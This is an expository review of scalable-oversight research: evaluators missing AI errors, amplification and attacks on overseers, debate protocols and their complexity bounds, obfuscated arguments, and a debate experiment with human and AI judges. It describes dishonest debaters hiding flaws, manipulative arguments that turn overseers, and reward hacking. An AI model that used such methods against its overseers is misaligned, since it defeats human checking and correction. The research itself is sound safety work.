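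Recchia and colleagues showed people arguments for both answers before they talked to the model. This made them more accurate when the model was wrong but did not significantly improve their accuracy overall. In a second study, people checked GPT-4's answers through online research and became more confident in them, including the wrong ones. Encouraging people to think harder may not solve this. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) tested prompts designed for that purpose, and none helped people judge whether AI-written plans and drafts contained errors significantly better than no prompt did.

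Experts miss many errors as well. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked an AI system's ratings of teaching videos, including some ratings with planted errors. They caught 44% of the errors and wrongly objected to 10% of the correct ratings. At these rates, if one rating in ten were wrong, about two-thirds of their objections would be mistaken. Larger errors were easier to catch, but the experts still noticed only 55% of the ratings that were four points off. They also rarely changed their own ratings after seeing the AI's, so noticing a problem didn't necessarily affect the feedback they gave.

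People and AI reviewers seem to notice different things. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) reports a survey about AI-written reviews at the AAAI-26 conference. Of the reviewers and organisers who responded, 46.6% thought the AI had raised concerns a person would have struggled to find, and 49.4% thought it had missed points a person would have caught. The survey measured opinions of the reviews, not their accuracy.

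Help can also turn random error into systematic error. If 101 evaluators read the same AI critique, any mistake in it reaches all of them, and a majority vote no longer removes it. *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026) offers weak evidence of this. Four people who read the same AI critique of a conference paper rated the paper 5, 5, 5 and 6, while its original reviewers gave it 3, 6, 6 and 8. With only four people in each group, the closer agreement could be chance. If the critique did cause it, the four ratings provide less independent evidence than they appear to.

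## Debate and the number of judgements a human must make

When an AI system's help could mislead an evaluator, one response is to show her very little text at a time, in pieces too small to hide a persuasive falsehood. This idea comes from work on amplification, in which many copies of an overseer (a person, or a model that imitates her) divide a hard question among themselves.

A high-bandwidth overseer sees the whole problem and spends between 15 minutes and a day on it. She can use everything she knows, including skills she couldn't explain, but a manipulative passage can mislead her, and she may pass it on to the others. A low-bandwidth overseer sees only short pieces from a limited list. "Bandwidth" here means how much information the overseer takes in at once, whereas "oversight bandwidth" means how much she gives in return.

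Paul Christiano's essay *Universality and Security Amplification* explains what small pieces are meant to achieve. He defines an attack as a sequence of messages, such as a clever argument, that makes an overseer stop cooperating. Extra copies of the overseer are no protection, because they would all fall for the same argument. But if the pieces are simple enough, people can search for attacks in advance. Ten people who each write a test message every 30 seconds produce about two million a year. Christiano would feel fairly safe with 100 million possible messages (about 27 bits) and unsafe with 10³⁰ (about 100 bits).

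The drawback is that some abilities are lost when a task is split up. Someone who learned French from examples can translate a sentence but can't break the translation into steps for people who each see only a few words. Christiano accepts that translations would get worse, and that the group might know only that it should consult a dictionary.

### Checking one step in a million

In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed that two AI systems take turns making short statements, after which a human judges which gave the most true, useful information. Ideally the disagreement narrows as they argue. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an AI that writes a large change to a program while another looks for faults in it. They may end up disagreeing only about which version of a library the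 company uses, which the judge can look up without understanding the rest of the program.

Cross-examination gets to the disputed point in one move:

1. One system, the proposer, writes down the result of every step in its computation.
2. The other, the challenger, points to one step that it says is wrong.
3. The judge checks only that step.

A learner can also use the position of an error to repair its answer, but in debate, knowing the position means the judge doesn't have to search for the error.

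*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) works out how much the judge has to read. It models the computation as a circuit of gates, each of which combines two yes-or-no values into one. An AND gate, for example, gives yes only if both its inputs are yes. Suppose the proposer says the circuit's final answer is no. If that is true, an honest proposer gets every gate right and the challenger has no error to point to. If the true answer is yes, the proposer must either write yes at the end, which the challenger can point out, or get at least one gate wrong.

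The debate query complexity of a question is the smallest number of bits that a judge must be able to read, from the input and the debate together, to reach the right verdict every time. It assumes that the debater on the right side plays well. (A "query" in this name means reading one bit, whereas elsewhere it has meant a request for feedback.) For a computation of 2²⁰ gates, or about a million, the judge reads:

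- 20 bits to find out which gate the challenger means
- 1 bit for the value the proposer wrote for that gate
- 2 bits for the values that go into it

The debate query complexity, which is the number of bits the judge must read, is at most log₂(number of gates) + 3. For a circuit with 2²⁰ gates, about a million, this limit is 23 bits, and doubling the length of the computation adds one bit to it. In a slower form of debate, the two systems trace their disagreement down through the circuit one gate at a time, and the judge reads a bit at each level. With a circuit 1,000 levels deep, the judge could have to read 1,001 bits.

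The judge reads 23 bits and returns one, which names the winner. Twenty of the 23 bits are only an address, which a program could look up for her. She then has to make only one judgement, about whether one step follows from its two inputs. Even the full 23 bits have only about 8 million possible values, well within the range that Christiano would trust to contain no attack.

The judge can't do much better than this when the answer depends on the whole input. If she reads at most ℓ bits and chooses each one based on those before it, there are at most 2^ℓ − 1 positions she could ever read. If the input has a million bits and any of them can affect the answer, she must therefore be able to read at least 20. Choosing positions at random and accepting an error rate of up to a third can lower this minimum by at most about three bits.

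It would be hard to prove that any easily computed question needs much more. If a question about n input bits had a debate query complexity of log₂ n + 6, the upper bound would imply that computing its answer takes at least 8n gates. The best lower bound Brown-Cohen and colleagues could cite for an explicit problem was about 5n gates.

### Which questions a debate can settle

Brown-Cohen and colleagues' main theorem is that a debate whose judge reads on the order of log n bits, where n is the input's length, can settle exactly the questions in a class called PSPACE/poly. This class includes questions far too hard to compute step by step in a reasonable time. PSPACE itself is the class of yes-or-no questions that a computer can answer with a moderate amount of memory (at most a fixed power of the input's length), however long it takes. It includes many questions about who can force a win in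 a two-player game. PSPACE/poly also allows the computer a reference sheet of moderate length, which may depend on the input's length but not its contents.

Irving and colleagues had shown that ideal debaters can settle any PSPACE question before a judge who does a moderate amount of computation. The proof adds cross-examination of that judge's computation, in which the proposer writes out every step and the challenger points to one mistake. The converse holds because a judge who reads so few bits has only a moderate number of places to look, so the debate can be cut to a moderate length and a table can describe everything she might do.

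A bound "on the order of log n" can include a large multiplier. For an input of a million bits, 20 queries is the minimum, although Brown-Cohen and colleagues write that such an input needs only around 20 regardless of how complex the problem is. Their upper bound is 63 bits if the original judge's computation takes n³ gates. That is still very little to read, and the assumptions matter more than the multiplier.

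Everyone must agree on the computation beforehand. People can agree on the steps of a tax calculation, but there is no agreed computation for deciding whether an explanation is clear.

The judge must also be right about whichever step she is shown. Suppose she would wrongly reject one correct step in 1,000. An honest computation of a million steps then contains about 1,000 steps that a dishonest challenger could dispute successfully. Her 99.9% accuracy doesn't prevent this, because the challenger chooses which step she sees. Asking more evaluators doesn't help if they all make the same mistakes.

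Finally, the theorem assumes debaters with unlimited computing power, so the challenger always finds the mistake if there is one. Real systems may detect that an argument contains a mistake but be unable to locate it.

### When neither debater can find the flaw

Suppose the proposer claims that a number with hundreds of digits is prime, when it is the product of two large primes. The proposer divides the possible factors, up to the number's square root, into ten ranges and claims of each range that it contains no factor. The challenger can use a quick test to show that the number isn't prime, so one of the ten claims must be false. But nobody has published a fast way to find out which. If the challenger guesses, the proposer divides that range into ten more, and each round makes it ten times less likely that the range the challenger has chosen contains a factor.

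Beth Barnes described this problem of obfuscated arguments in 2020, after it came up in debate experiments. The debaters can avoid it by writing out the whole argument, down to claims a human could judge, because the challenger can then check every part. But the full argument for a large problem may be far too long to write.

Prover-estimator debate was the first method to deal with obfuscation without writing everything out. The challenger, called the estimator, gives each sub-claim a probability of being true and no longer has to find the flaw. The proposer, called the prover, has to pick a sub-claim where the estimate is wrong and say whether it is too high or too low. Suppose one of 99 sub-claims is false and neither system can tell which. The estimator gives each a 98/99 chance of being true. Whichever one the prover picks, the estimate is probably off by only 1/99, so the prover earns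 almost nothing for its obscure argument.

The prover-estimator paper by Brown-Cohen and colleagues proves that an estimator with somewhat more computing power than the prover can compete with it. The July 2026 version corrects an error in the main theorem of an earlier preprint, which defined stable arguments incorrectly. The guarantee holds only on average over many questions, so a particular wrong answer can go undetected, and the estimator's strategy has to suit the prover it faces. The computation allowed to the estimator also includes a factor of 2^(3q) for q sub-claims, which exceeds 10⁸⁹ for 99 sub-claims, so the prover has to split each claim into only a few parts.

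### Spot checks on uncertain evidence

In *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (October 2026), Li, Xun and colleagues replaced the estimates with random spot checks. Their protocol is meant for arguments that combine many uncertain human judgements, as in social science. For example, everyone might agree to accept a claim if most of the 99 published papers on it are sound and support it.

If the proposer says that 66 of the papers support the claim, the challenger can test it with a few checks. The claim is false only if at most 49 papers support it, so at least 17 of the 66 would have to be misreported. A random pick from the 66 would then find a misreported paper at least a quarter of the time. If the proposer instead says that exactly 50 papers support the claim, a single misreported paper would overturn it. A random pick might find that paper only one time in 50, and the challenger would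 have to check all 50 to be sure.

The protocol measures this difference by the argument's sensitivity (formally, its fractional block sensitivity). To calculate it, give each sub-claim i a weight tᵢ of zero or more, so that any set of sub-claims whose reversal would overturn the conclusion has a total weight of at least 1. The sensitivity is the smallest total that makes this possible:

ρ = min (t₁ + t₂ + … + t_q)

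The sensitivity is 4 for a claim that rests on two-thirds of a large number of papers, and 66/17, or about 3.9, for one that rests on 66 of 99. It rises to 50 for a claim that rests on 50 of 99 papers, and to 99 for a chain of 99 steps that must all be right. This is why a long mathematical proof is poorly suited to spot checks and is better checked by a proof-checking program.

A debate then runs as follows:

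1. The proposer splits its claim into sub-claims and says which of them are true.
2. The challenger calculates the sensitivity. If it is above an agreed limit ρ, the proposer loses.
3. Otherwise the challenger picks one sub-claim at random, with probabilities in proportion to the weights, and the proposer has to defend it in the same way.
4. After d rounds, a human judges the one claim that is left.

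If the proposer's claim is false, correcting the sub-claims it misreported would overturn the conclusion, so their weights add up to at least 1. The challenger therefore picks one of them with probability at least 1/ρ. Over d rounds, the chance of ending on a false claim is at least 1/ρ^d. The challenger only needs to understand how the conclusion depends on the sub-claims, not which of them are false, so the proposer gains nothing by hiding the flaw.

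If each of the 99 papers rests on 99 further claims, and each of those on 99 more, the full argument has 99³ = 970,299 claims at the bottom. With a sensitivity of 4 at each of the three levels, a run catches a dishonest proposer at least once in 4³ = 64 times. Li and colleagues' protocol therefore needs about 64 runs, times a logarithmic factor that makes a miss very unlikely. 191 runs are enough for a 95% chance of catching the proposer. If every level rested on 50 of 99, a run might succeed only once in 125,000.

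Each run ends in one human judgement, and most of these judgements reveal little. If honest and dishonest proposers are equally common and a run has a 1 in 64 chance of catching a dishonest one, its result carries about 0.008 bits of information about whether the proposer is honest. At five minutes per judgement (an invented figure), 191 runs would take a person 16 hours.

Li and colleagues note that an older protocol, doubly-efficient debate, needs only one human judgement for the same problem, but the debaters must write out the whole argument, working through all 970,299 claims. Their own protocol uses less computing power but more human time. Which one takes fewer resources overall depends on whether the full argument is short enough for the debaters to write.

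They also prove a matching lower bound. If the argument has a sensitivity of at least ρ at every step and its final questions are all different, then a checker with an error probability of at most ε must consult human judgement at least (1 − 2ε)ρ^d times. For ρ = 4, d = 3 and a 5% error rate, that is at least 58 times. The bound treats human judgement as a black box, meaning the checker can ask for judgements but can't see how they are made. It counts the challenger's consultations as well as the judge's. The older protocol can use a single judgement from the judge only because its challenger already knows what she would say about the other claims.

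Compared with prover-estimator debate, the new protocol gives a guarantee for every individual question and makes honesty each debater's best strategy whatever the other does. It still rejects some true claims. For example, a proposer loses if it can support a true conclusion with only 50 of 99 papers.

The theorem also treats the human's answer to the final claim as correct by definition. If she makes random mistakes on 1% of final claims, an honest proposer has an 85% chance of losing at least one of 191 runs, so a single loss no longer proves dishonesty. The developer would have to compare loss rates, which might be 1% for an honest proposer and 2.5% for a dishonest one. Telling these apart with a 5% risk of error either way takes roughly 800 runs, or more than 6,000 if she makes mistakes on 10% of final claims. "Fuzzy" judgements can therefore be checked in few runs only if people answer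 the final claims reliably.

### An experiment with human and AI judges

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested whether debate helps judges in practice. They wrote 100 pairs of statements, each with one true and one false, about ten scientific and technological developments such as supersonic aircraft and black hole images. For each pair, two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 defended opposing statements in three turns of up to 100 words.

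The 507 human participants were not experts, and the researchers told them not to look anything up. Each picked the statement they believed, read one debate or questioned a single AI advisor, and then chose again. The advisor argued for one of the two statements, which could be the true one or the false one. Some participants who read a debate answered their last question about a related statement instead, to test whether their learning carried over. Others who read a debate then discussed it in a group. Several AI models also judged the debates.

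| Judge and format | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|
| One person, debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| One person, single advisor | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| One person, debate, then a related question | 50.6% | 58.4% |
| Three people, votes weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% |
| GPT-5.2, debate | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, debate | 85.3% | 79.0% |
| Gemma-3-4B, debate | 72.3% | 47.5% |

The gain for individual people was statistically significant, but the group that read debates started well below the 50% expected from guessing, so guessing again would also have raised its accuracy. The group's changes of mind are better evidence, because 19 of the 54 people who were wrong at first switched to the true statement, while 4 of the 38 who were right switched to the false one. In the group with the single advisor, slightly more people switched from the true statement to the false one than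 the reverse, yet the group's average confidence rose from 57 to 73 on a scale of 100.

Even so, the judgements after a debate carried little information. With 92 people, the measured accuracy of 57.6% is compatible with a true accuracy of anywhere from about 47% to 68%, so it isn't clearly better than guessing. If the true accuracy is 57.6% and both kinds of error are equally common, each judgement carries at most 0.017 bits about which statement is true, whereas the theorems assume a judge who delivers a full bit.

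Carro and colleagues found that voting did better. After the fact, they sorted people who had read the same debate into groups of three and counted their votes. Discussion did not improve accuracy, which was 63.0% before groups talked about the debate they had read and 62.2% afterwards. Confidence gave some indication of who was right, since people who were at least 75% confident after the debate were right 74% of the time.

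The results for AI judges were mixed. Debate significantly improved GPT-5.2's accuracy and significantly reduced that of Gemma-3-4B, a small open model. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy also fell, though this could be due to chance, and three other commercial models changed little. These results are for models judging with their existing knowledge. When the researchers instructed models to hold a true or false belief beforehand, debate significantly helped Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o but not the other commercial models.

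Larger panels of AI judges did no better than small ones. When three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 had to agree on a verdict, discussion lowered their accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0%. In seven-judge panels drawn from five models, discussion raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3%, but those judges also had varied personas, so the mix of models may not explain the gain.

Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it supplies facts the judge lacks. The AI judges had probably already seen most of the relevant facts in training, so debate had less room to improve their judgements. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) studied tasks such as programming, where the judge can see both the problem and the proposed answer. According to Carro and colleagues' summary, debate helped there only when the debaters were better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones.

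The experiment didn't test cross-examination or spot checks. Its judges read up to 600 words of argument and had to decide whom to believe. If one debater says that Concorde carried passengers from 1976 and the other says that no such aircraft ever worked reliably, a judge who can't look it up has no single step to check. Rhetoric could then sway the judge, and *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) examines whether rhetorical strategies give one side an advantage with human judges. No expert had verified the statements debated in the experiment. They were also simple factual claims, whereas in theory debate helps most with long arguments that have many steps.

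### Checking an answer and saying what people want

Irving and colleagues proposed debate as a way for AI systems to learn complex human goals. The theorems address a narrower problem, bounding the work needed to check an answer against a standard that already exists. In the definition of debate query complexity, both debaters and the judge know in advance which function they are evaluating. In the spot-check protocol, they know how the sub-claims combine, and a human's judgement of a final claim counts as true.

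A debate can settle whether a reply has more than 200 words with the judge reading hardly any of it, but it can't settle whether 200 words is the length limit the evaluator wants. If her limit could be any of 1,024 numbers and the debaters know nothing about her, no amount of debate will reduce the 10 bits of uncertainty. She still has to answer ten yes-or-no questions or state the number.

The same problem arises when the final claims are value judgements, such as whether a sentence is condescending. An honest proposer has to report correctly what people would say about every sub-claim it lists, although a human will judge only one of them. Li and colleagues let the proposer consult human judgement for this. A debate with d levels of q sub-claims each needs on the order of d × q × Q consultations, where Q is the number needed to settle one sub-claim. With three levels of 99 sub-claims, that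 is about 300 consultations even if each sub-claim needs just one.

If a model can already predict people's answers, people don't have to give them. But the model must have learned to predict them from people's writing or feedback, and the theorems don't limit how much of either that takes. Experiments on debate training have provided little evidence about this so far. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) used a weaker AI judge to train a stronger model and measured whether the stronger model's final answers were correct. The paper warns that results may differ on tasks involving value judgements or ambiguous correctness.
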